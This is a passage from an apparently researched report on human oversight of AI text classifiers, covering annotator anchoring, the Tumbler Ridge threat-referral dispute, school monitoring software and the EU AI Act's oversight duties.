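The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how far the suggestions anchored people. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included such a group. Its 410 annotators assigned themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, to excerpts from community conversations. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. When annotators worked alone, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked, compared with 81% to 87% when they saw its suggestions. Seeing the suggestions made people more confident but no faster. As in the hiring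 experiment with biased recommendations, people mostly accepted advice they were free to reject.

### The circle

Using the corrected labels to test the model that suggested them can inflate its score. Schroeder and colleagues did this on purpose with GPT-4, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Its answers were the same both times, so the score rose only because the reference labels had moved towards them.

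Agreement between annotators, the usual check on label quality, won't reveal that a model's suggestions have influenced them. All five annotators agreed with 8% of GPT-4's themes when they worked alone, and with up to 38% after seeing them. A team that saw agreement rise like this might conclude that its guidelines had become clearer. If it then trained the next model on those labels, that model would learn the old model's patterns, and the team would mistake them for human judgement.

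The labels can also change what researchers conclude about the people they study. Annotators working alone found four excerpts in which somebody based a decision about vaccination on data, but they found 19 with GPT-4's suggestions.

Using a second model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. Llama's F1 was 0.44 against the labels of people who worked alone but 0.62 against GPT-4's, so the two models' labels resembled each other more than either resembled the annotators'. Kath and colleagues describe a project that created 48,330 labels for media bias by majority vote among language models. Such a vote can reduce the effect of one model's quirks, but it will preserve any that the models share. Kath and colleagues also report that some model families apply the label "abusive" too rarely and others too often.

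A simple precaution is to have people label a random part of the test set without seeing any suggested labels, and to score the model only on that part. Texas's exam scorers already work without seeing the automated scoring engine's score.

### Agreement, accuracy and legitimacy

Agreement means only that two sets of labels match. Calling a classifier accurate also requires good reason to treat one set as correct. Legitimacy depends on whether the people whose posts the platform judges have good reason to accept the standard and the way the platform chose it.

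If a platform bans a slur in all circumstances, a classifier that removes the gay man's greeting to his friends is accurate under the policy, even if most of his friends would have left the post up. Whether the ban is legitimate depends partly on who had a say in it and whether users can challenge it. Meta claims that its AI makes fewer mistakes than people, but it judges mistakes by its own standard, so the claim doesn't address objections to that standard.

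A classifier can agree closely with users' judgement and still have little legitimacy. Chen and Lee cite a study of posts in which people described their own experiences of racism. Both algorithms and ordinary users were disproportionately likely to flag these posts as toxic, and Black users who saw this felt that they belonged less. Matching the classifier more closely to the judgement of the users who flagged the posts would have made the problem worse.

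### Choosing a standard

One answer is that a classifier should match a written policy, applied consistently. Users can read the policy in advance and argue about it in public, and the outcome of an appeal can depend on its wording. Practitioners interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that platforms have to take a stand, since there is no global set of values to adopt. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small language model built to apply written policies. Two platforms could use the same model even if their rules were opposite.

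A written policy still needs interpretation. According to *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), annotators of German hate speech have often disagreed even under detailed guidelines. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave several models the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, and found that when two models reached different decisions, they also tended to cite different rules. Adding a sentence to a policy may also have unintended effects. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed slurs are allowed to the policy given to Google's ShieldGemma, the model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, as intended, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it would miss more real abuse.

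Another answer is to follow the majority. This gives everyone's view equal weight and makes it harder for a small, determined group to decide what everyone else may say. To simulate the effect on different readers, Chen and Lee drew teams of 20 moderators from their respondents, removed the comments the moderators wanted gone, and measured how much less toxic the rest seemed to each group. With teams that matched the US population, perceived toxicity fell by 26.6% for Hispanic readers. For Black readers it fell by only 10.6% to 13.5% across four realistic mixes of moderators. When five moderators voted on each comment, Black readers did worse than white readers until about 60% of the moderators were Black.

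The simulation measures how removals benefit readers but leaves out the harm to people whose posts are removed. A speaker of African American English may want more racist posts removed and also have their own harmless posts repeatedly removed by moderators. If a platform only lowered its threshold for removal, it would remove more racist posts but also more harmless ones.

A third approach records the spread of annotators' opinions instead of a single label. If 40% of annotators found a post hateful, that figure would be kept, and the platform could demote posts at 40% and remove those at 80%. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys methods of this kind, along with datasets that record who gave which label. Training a classifier to predict a range of opinion is difficult, though. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* tried a model with a separate output for each annotator, and the gap in accuracy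 between agreed and disputed posts grew from 22 points to 28. Somebody also has to choose the 40% and 80% thresholds, which again raises the question of whose standard counts.

The last proposal is to give extra weight to the people a post targets, because they bear most of the harm and may recognise insults that others miss. A method called jury learning lets a platform specify which groups a classifier should learn from and in what proportions. But agreement among the 21 annotators of reclaimed slurs was low, so a platform would still have to decide which members of a group to listen to. It would also have to work out whom a post targets before choosing the jury, and some posts are quarrels between two groups that both feel attacked.

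The case for giving the targeted group's judgement extra weight is strongest on what a phrase means. Black teenagers in Atlanta know more than a national sample does about whether a word is an insult among them, which is partly a question of fact. But whether a platform should allow insults of that severity concerns everyone who uses it, including the people whose posts would be removed. If annotators answered the two questions separately, a platform could give the targeted group more weight on meaning without giving it the final say on what to allow.

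## Threats of violence and self-harm: what happens after the alert

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. Employees reviewed the account and the company closed it, but nobody told the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. The lawsuits that followed are mostly about how much evidence justifies telling the police after employees have reviewed an alert, and who decides.

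Schools make similar decisions far more often, because many use software that scans pupils' writing for signs of self-harm and violence. Serious plans are so rare that even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Whoever sets the threshold for calling the police therefore has to accept missing some plans, reporting some harmless people, or both.

### The decisions about one account

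O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister about two weeks after the shooting. The main steps were:

1. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers.
2. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police.
3. OpenAI decided that the user had broken the rules, and banned the account.
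4. It also decided that the case did not meet its threshold for a referral.
5. The user opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting people who return after a ban, but it discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public.
6. After the shooting, OpenAI gave the police information about the shooter's use of ChatGPT, including the second account.

The third and fourth steps, a ban and a referral to the police, require different kinds of judgement. The decision to ban depends on what the user has already written, while the decision to refer depends on what they might do next. OpenAI can reverse a ban on appeal, but it can't undo a police visit. A ban also does nothing about the danger, and may make it harder to see, because the company can no longer read what the person writes unless it finds their next account.

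About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge suspect, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect's ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn't Alert Police*. AM 920 The Answer's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company's threshold for alerting police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

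The word "imminent" matters here because the attack was eight months away. A reviewer who was sure the user would eventually hurt somebody could still have concluded that she would not do it soon. A threshold that requires imminent danger suits a person who writes that they are leaving for the school now, but it works poorly for someone who returns to the same idea for months.

### What the lawsuits allege and how OpenAI replies

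Seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. Another 30 people who were at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. As Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, the new suits also allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them. Chris Lehane leads that team but is not a defendant.

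| Question | The lawsuits | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the risk? | Investigators found a credible threat to real people | Reviewers did not identify credible and imminent planning |
| Who decided? | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Neither Lehane nor Altman was involved |
| Why not tell the police? | To protect the company's reputation and valuation | The case did not meet the threshold, and public relations played no part |

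No court has tested any of these claims. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes it to be true but doesn't know it first-hand. British Columbia's own lawsuit, filed on 21 September, also alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. That allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article.

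Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false". He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that they define and apply the standards for referrals. The denials that Bond quotes are about who decided and why. An investigator may still have recommended a referral, and a colleague may have honestly judged that the case fell below the threshold. The plaintiffs want all of OpenAI's internal documents on the decision, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). Those documents would be much better evidence than either side's public statements.

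### Where the litigation stands

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

By November there were 41 lawsuits, and OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss them all. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that OpenAI mainly argues that the US Constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as free speech, as it does books and video games, and that neither the company nor Altman had a duty to warn the police.

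Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, bases his argument for such a duty on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. The comparison has limits, because a therapist chooses to take on a patient and can ask questions before deciding how serious a threat is, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read past conversations. But Stacey's point doesn't depend on a licence, because OpenAI may be the only organisation that learns of a plan when someone confides in ChatGPT.

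On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, but not the passages about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had wanted the conversations kept sealed, citing British Columbia privacy law among other reasons. Corley noted that nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest and that its government wanted the records unsealed (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

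Both sides have since filed new papers, which EconoTimes summarises in *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). In a motion dated 6 December, OpenAI says that ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and urged her to seek professional help in over 500 messages. OpenAI also says that more than 10,000 messages never mentioned the school or any of the plaintiffs. In an amended complaint filed two days later, Stacey alleges that OpenAI twice rejected the recommendation to tell the police. The judge will hear the motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027 and has not ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

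### OpenAI's changed referral rule

OpenAI now applies its threshold more flexibly. O'Leary explains that a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT, and that reviewers can now refer a case without those details. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She writes that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

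That statement is strong evidence that the threshold determined the outcome, because the same conversations lead to the opposite decision under a different rule. It also weakens the argument from the 10,000 messages that named no school, because under the new criteria a missing target does not rule out a referral.

But OpenAI chose the new criteria with experts' help "several months" before the letter, so probably before the shooting. O'Leary doesn't mention any effort to review accounts that the company had closed under the old criteria. When an organisation lowers its threshold, the cases that fell just short of the old one are obvious ones to review, and the employees who debated this account would presumably have remembered it.

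OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process as it stood in April. Classifiers and other tools flag a conversation or account, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer can dismiss the alert, find a breach of the rules or pass the case on. Investigators then assess the most serious cases against structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

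The wording is therefore almost the same as before, although O'Leary says the account, which fell below the old threshold, would meet the new one. An outsider who read both versions could not tell why. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep its detailed criteria private, but it could publish invented cases that fall just above and just below the threshold.

Under an earlier OpenAI policy described by Gizmodo, ChatGPT was meant to acknowledge the feelings of users who wanted to hurt themselves and direct them to help, while threats to others went to human reviewers and possibly the police. Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may now receive an alert if the system and human reviewers detect acute distress, but they cannot read the conversations. In April, OpenAI was also planning to let adults name a trusted contact it could notify.

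If an alert is wrong, a message to a parent usually does less damage than a police visit, so it makes sense to message a parent on weaker evidence. The message could still harm a teenager whose distress is about that parent.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations contain a real plan for violence. A classifier flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers read every alert and report 80% of the flagged plans that are real and 5% of the false alarms to the police.

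| | Real plans | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Reported to the police | 72 | about 500 |
| Not reported | 28 | about 9,999,400 |

The reviewers face about 10,090 alerts, of which fewer than one in 100 is real. Reading them takes about 840 hours at five minutes each. The police receive about 572 reports, of which one in eight is real. The police never hear about 28 plans, because the classifier missed 10 and the reviewers dismissed 18.

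The reviewers do a great deal of good in this example, because without them the police would have to deal with 10,090 reports. But the way they raise the share of real reports also shows how hard the task is:

odds after review = odds before review × (share of real plans reported / share of false alarms reported)

For every 90 real plans sent to reviewers, there are 10,000 false alarms. Reviewers report 80% of the real plans and 5% of the false alarms, or 72 and 500 respectively, so only about one in eight reports concerns a real plan. For half of the reports to concern real plans, reviewers would have to be 111 times as likely to report a real plan as a false alarm, rather than 16 times. If they still reported 80% of the real plans, they could report only 0.7% of the false alarms.

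Accuracy is a poor measure of performance when the target is rare. These reviewers are right on 95% of alerts, but they would be right on 99% if they dismissed every alert unread. A manager who rewarded accuracy, or treated a high share of false reports as carelessness, would push reviewers towards dismissing real plans.

Real plans are probably rarer than one in 100,000 conversations on a service with hundreds of millions of users. If only 10 of the 10 million conversations contained one, the same classifier and reviewers would send the police about 7 real reports and 500 false ones.

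The example also treats all false alarms as alike. Many would be easy to dismiss, such as questions about a film or a history essay, but others would come from angry people who write about revenge and never act. Their conversations may look just like the ones that precede an attack. We now know how the Tumbler Ridge case ended, but the reviewers in June 2025 did not, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts belonged to people who hurt no one.

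### Choosing how many false reports to accept

Reviewers can report more of the real plans if they also report more harmless people. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two show what might happen with a stricter or looser reporting rule.

| Rule | Real alerts reported | False alerts reported | Real reports | False reports | Plans missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 1% | 45 | 100 | 55 |
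| Middle | 80% | 5% | 72 | 500 | 28 |
| Loose | 90% | 20% | 81 | 2,000 | 19 |

The middle rule finds 27 more plans than the strict one and adds 400 false reports, or about 15 for each extra plan. The loose rule finds another 9 and adds 1,500 more false reports, or about 167 for each. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. A strict rule catches the clearest cases, and as the rule is loosened, each extra plan found brings more false reports with it.

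Whether 167 false reports are too many depends on what the police do with them. If an officer checks a few records and makes a phone call, most people would probably accept that to prevent a shooting. If armed officers arrive at the homes of 167 people, some of them in a mental health crisis, the visits could get somebody killed. False reports also take up time that the police could spend on real ones.

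After the shooting, an OpenAI spokesperson made a version of this argument, saying that the company weighs privacy against safety and tries to avoid the unintended consequences of overly broad referrals (CGTN, 2026). The concern is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the June 2025 threshold was right. To judge that, we would need to know how many accounts OpenAI refers, how many of those referrals the police find credible, and what happened to people who fell just short of the threshold.

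### School software that reads pupils' writing

Some of these figures are available for schools, because public bodies have to release records that companies can keep private. One widely used program, Gaggle, scans what pupils write on their school accounts and alerts officials to possible bullying, self-harm or violence.

Gaggle alerted officials in the Lawrence, Kansas, school district to more than 1,200 incidents in 10 months, and the officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, according to data the Associated Press obtained from the district (Fortune, 2025). More than 200 of these false alarms came from homework. Officials called pupils from one photography class to the principal's office because the software had apparently detected nudity.

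More than a third of Gaggle's alerts were worth attention, compared with fewer than one in 100 from the classifier in the worked example, but the two figures measure different things. A school may count an alert as useful if it leads to a talk with an unhappy pupil, and unhappy pupils are much more common than pupils planning to kill. The Lawrence figures also can't show how many pupils in danger the software missed, because nobody checks the writing it doesn't flag.

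A school district in Vancouver, Washington, received alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils in a year, about 10% of its enrolment, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press. At the district's arts school, the alerts concerned about one in four pupils. One pupil there had to go to the principal's office because of a mildly violent scene in a short story. Pupils who write a lot of fiction may give the software more to flag.

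Some staff see a benefit even in false alarms. A counsellor in the district told the reporters that an alert lets her meet a pupil she might not know and build a relationship. That benefit depends on the response being a conversation, so the same kind of alert can be worth sending to a counsellor but not to the police. In a case described in The Morning Sun's *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students*, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after her school's software flagged an offensive joke she had made in an online chat with classmates.

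Monitoring can also harm pupils who never trigger an alert. A commentary in News From The States argues that pupils may stop writing about violence or depression, and stop confiding in teachers. That would reduce alerts and make pupils who need help harder to find. Stored alerts can also be exposed. The Vancouver district accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents, which anybody with the link could read, according to The Seattle Times and The Associated Press' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*.

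It is uncertain whether the software prevents deaths. Staff can often describe a pupil they reached because of an alert, but they can't know what would have happened without it. A single district is also too small to show an effect on deaths. If one pupil in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, a district of 22,000 would expect about two deaths a year. Even if the software prevented a quarter of them, nobody could distinguish the change from chance. A useful study would have to compare hundreds of districts over several years, preferably ones that started using the software at randomly chosen times.

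Lawrence pupils have sued their district in federal court, alleging "drag-net searches" of everybody's writing without suspicion, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. The district asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly because it no longer uses Gaggle. It had switched to ManagedMethods, which offers the same kind of monitoring, Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*.

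### Who should set the threshold

Chatbot companies currently decide mostly for themselves when to alert the authorities. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, points out that no clear legal framework requires these alerts, and that companies face no enforceable consequences when they get it wrong. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are those who make money from them.

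Companies have the advantage that they can see how people really use a chatbot and can change a bad rule within days. But their interests may lead them to report too few people or too many. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI kept quiet to protect its reputation. Now that it has faced 41 lawsuits over a case it didn't report, the same concern could just as easily lead it to report too many people, since those it reports wrongly will seldom make the news.

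Courts could impose a duty to warn, but they would define it case by case, always after someone had been harmed and a company had failed to report the threat. They would not hear from the 500 harmless people in the example. A law that punished missed threats but not false reports would have the same bias toward reporting.

The stronger case is for legislators to choose the trade-off, because it balances some people's safety against other people's privacy. They could specify what kind of evidence requires a report, protect companies that follow the rule in good faith, and make those companies publish the results. OpenAI already publishes counts for child sexual exploitation. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, in the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such cases. A similar count for threats would be more useful if it included how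 many reports the police found credible.

A clearing house for threats might also bring together evidence that different organisations hold. A company sees what somebody wrote but usually doesn't know whether they own a gun or have threatened a classmate. The police or a school may know that but have never seen the conversations. Specialists with both kinds of information might dismiss many false reports without sending anyone to the person's home. However, a new organisation would then hold sensitive records about thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Threats are also a much harder subject for such a system than child abuse images, because the image is itself evidence of a crime.

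### A reader without the authority to act

If the plaintiffs are right, the people who read the conversations in June 2025 could recommend calling the police but could not make the call, so they lacked the power to change the outcome, which is Sterz and colleagues' first condition for effective oversight. If OpenAI is right, the people responsible had that power and applied a threshold that the company has since loosened. In either case, neither better detection nor a more attentive reader would have changed the decision.

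Giving every reviewer the right to call the police would be a poor remedy, because with hundreds of reviewers the outcome would depend on who opened the alert, and one anxious reviewer could send officers to dozens of homes. A company could instead let two trained investigators make a police referral together, and require anyone who overrules them to have read the conversation and to record a reason. Public relations managers should have no vote on referrals, whatever the courts find about this case.

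The company would also need to check the alerts that reviewers dismiss. Only 18 of about 9,518 are real in the worked example, so a random sample would contain very few real ones. The company would probably find more by rereading the cases on which reviewers disagreed, and again whenever the rule changes or the same person opens another account. An account that a dozen employees had argued about would have been one of the first to reread. Even then, a report to the police in the summer of 2025 might not have prevented the attack, since they would have needed a reason to act on it months before the attack.

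## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: human oversight as a legal duty

EU law will soon require some organisations to give their overseers the authority that OpenAI's reviewers may have lacked. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job. Both duties start on 2 December 2027 for software that ranks CVs or marks exams. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many mistakes the overseers catch, and researchers disagree about how well people can oversee these systems.

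### Which text classifiers count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under Annex I or Annex III of the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI in areas such as education, employment, public benefits, policing and the courts. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices, and some of the AI in those products is also high-risk. Most high-risk text classifiers will fall under Annex III.

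The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring and CV-sorting software as examples of high-risk AI. In a longer list of employment examples, the Commission treats a program that ranks candidates as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its rankings are still a primary input to their decisions. An employer therefore can't take such a tool out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer.

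| Use of the classifier | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking CVs | Yes | It influences who gets an interview |
| Scoring applicants' written answers | Yes | It influences who gets an interview |
| Scoring exams | Yes | It can affect a person's education and career |
| Organising the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it | No | It is a narrow procedural task |
| Finding discriminatory wording in job adverts | No | It doesn't select candidates |
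| Suggesting changes to an applicant's own CV | No | The applicant uses it, not the employer |

Annex III doesn't list content moderation (which the Digital Services Act covers), the screening of medical studies, or a chatbot company's search for threats in its users' conversations. The duty of oversight therefore doesn't apply to some of the classifiers whose mistakes can do the most harm.

### What the provider must build

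Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 applications for nursing jobs and uses a program to pick 50 for a recruiter to read. The program's developer is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer. Article 14 is mainly about the provider. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page includes the July 2026 amendments and shows no change to this article.

Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed, with a suitable interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer (such as a hospital) to carry out, or do both.

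Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do:

| Ability | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | The recruiter notices that the program has stopped picking nurses who trained abroad |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter knows that a high rank can make a weak CV look strong |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of being a good nurse |
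| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The recruiter can open any of the 950 rejected applications and invite the applicant |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar | The recruiter can halt the program before it sends out rejections |

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the whole list, so a provider has some room to argue that its system needs less.

The second ability is the weakest protection because the provider must help overseers remain aware of automation bias but doesn't have to show that this awareness changes their decisions. In the American hiring experiment, the AI's advice swayed even people who rated it as poor.

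The strictest rule, in paragraph 5, applies only to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, and not to text classifiers. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. A program that rejected applicants by itself could apparently comply if someone was able to monitor it and reverse its decisions (a "human on the loop").

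### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the hospital must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. If the hospital has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

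The deployer may otherwise organise the work as it likes. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, criticise the Act for having no rules on how long a person may oversee a system or on oversight by the organisation as a whole. The hospital could assign one recruiter to watch the program all day, even after their attention has faded.

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. A chart can show who is responsible, but not whether that person has ever overridden the program or has time to read a rejected application.

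The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act and weakens a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding. High-risk systems must still have trained overseers.

The other amendment may improve oversight more in practice. It allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An employer needs such data to calculate whether its reviewers reduce a program's bias or add to it.

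### Later dates and unfinished standards

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

A provider that has sold a type and model of system before the duties begin can keep selling it without meeting them until its design changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, the original Act set a final deadline of August 2030. If a CV program runs on another company's language model, it may be hard to say whether a routine update of that model counts as a significant design change.

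A provider is presumed to comply with the law if it follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published for that purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

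The standard on human oversight is one of those still unfinished. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards body, the public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026. To save time, the standards bodies decided in 2025 to skip the final vote on certain delayed drafts if the public enquiry goes well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments on such a draft will be addressed in the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, providers could be following the first version before the standards bodies have addressed the comments on the draft.

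The European Commission's guidance is also incomplete. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help a company work out whether its system is high-risk, but they aren't binding, and guidelines on the high-risk requirements are still to come. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

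### When the score is already the decision

Employers in the EU are subject to rules on automated decisions even before 2027. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example.

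There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

A decision still falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if human involvement is only token, such as an employee clicking "confirm" on everything. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 22 can also apply when one company calculates a score and another makes the decision.

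The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and argued that the lenders made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

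The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign or end a contract. The judges reasoned that applicants would otherwise lose their protection, because the agency could say it hadn't decided anything and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

By the same reasoning, if the hospital's recruiter almost never invites an applicant with a low score, a court might treat the score as the decision, even though the recruiter signs the rejections. It is still unclear how heavily a person must rely on a score for it to count as the decision. The override rate alone can't show how heavily a recruiter relies on the score, because a recruiter who reads every application and agrees with the program has the same rate as one who reads none and accepts every score.

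A program that rejects nurses by itself while somebody monitors it might therefore satisfy Article 14, but it would still need one of the three exceptions in the GDPR. That could change, because the Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR. They were still under negotiation when the Omnibus entered into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

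### Green's case against relying on overseers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that most of them assume people can provide oversight that the evidence suggests they can't.

Green divides the policies into three groups. The first restricts decisions made solely by a machine, which does little about the many tools that already involve a person. The second requires an official to make the final decision, but officials often defer to bad advice and override good advice, and their overrides can introduce their own prejudices. The third requires "meaningful" oversight, for example by someone who understands the algorithm and can reject its advice. Green argues that explanations haven't reliably helped people tell good advice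 from bad, and that being allowed to override an algorithm doesn't make people able to do it well.

Other research supports much of this. In the meta-analysis of a hundred experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an experiment in which a simple explanation helped more people notice that an algorithm was biased, but their decisions got no better on average. Walter also cites Stevenson and Doleac's study of American judges, who would have jailed considerably fewer people without making the public less safe if they had followed an algorithm's recommendations.

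Green's second objection is that when a law relies on oversight that doesn't work, a government can defend a flawed tool by pointing to the person who has the final say. In 2016, for instance, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a criminal risk score at sentencing, partly because they could disregard it. When a flawed tool does harm, the official who followed it gets the blame, while the vendor and the managers who bought it can say that it was only advisory.

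He would therefore require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only if it won democratic approval.

Green would accept human oversight where there is evidence for it, and Walter wants a test for every high-risk use. They therefore disagree less than Walter suggests when he counts Green among those who would abandon oversight altogether.

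The criticism that oversight legitimises bad tools applies less to the AI Act than to a law that relies on oversight alone. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data and meet accuracy standards, and Article 14 particularly targets the risks that remain after these measures. But the Act has no equivalent of Green's public review, and a provider can comply without ever watching a recruiter use its program.

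Corrêa and colleagues also mention two reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. One is accountability, since a program can't be held liable. The other is empathy. For example, a teacher may learn that a pupil's marks have fallen because she is caring for her siblings. These are good reasons to let somebody hear an appeal, but much weaker reasons to have a recruiter confirm 950 rejections.

### The hotline in Allegheny County

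The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's tool calculates a score from 1 to 20 from government records, such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare services or the courts. It doesn't use what the caller says, so it is not a text classifier. Call screeners see the score and decide whether to send somebody to investigate. The highest scores trigger an investigation by default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

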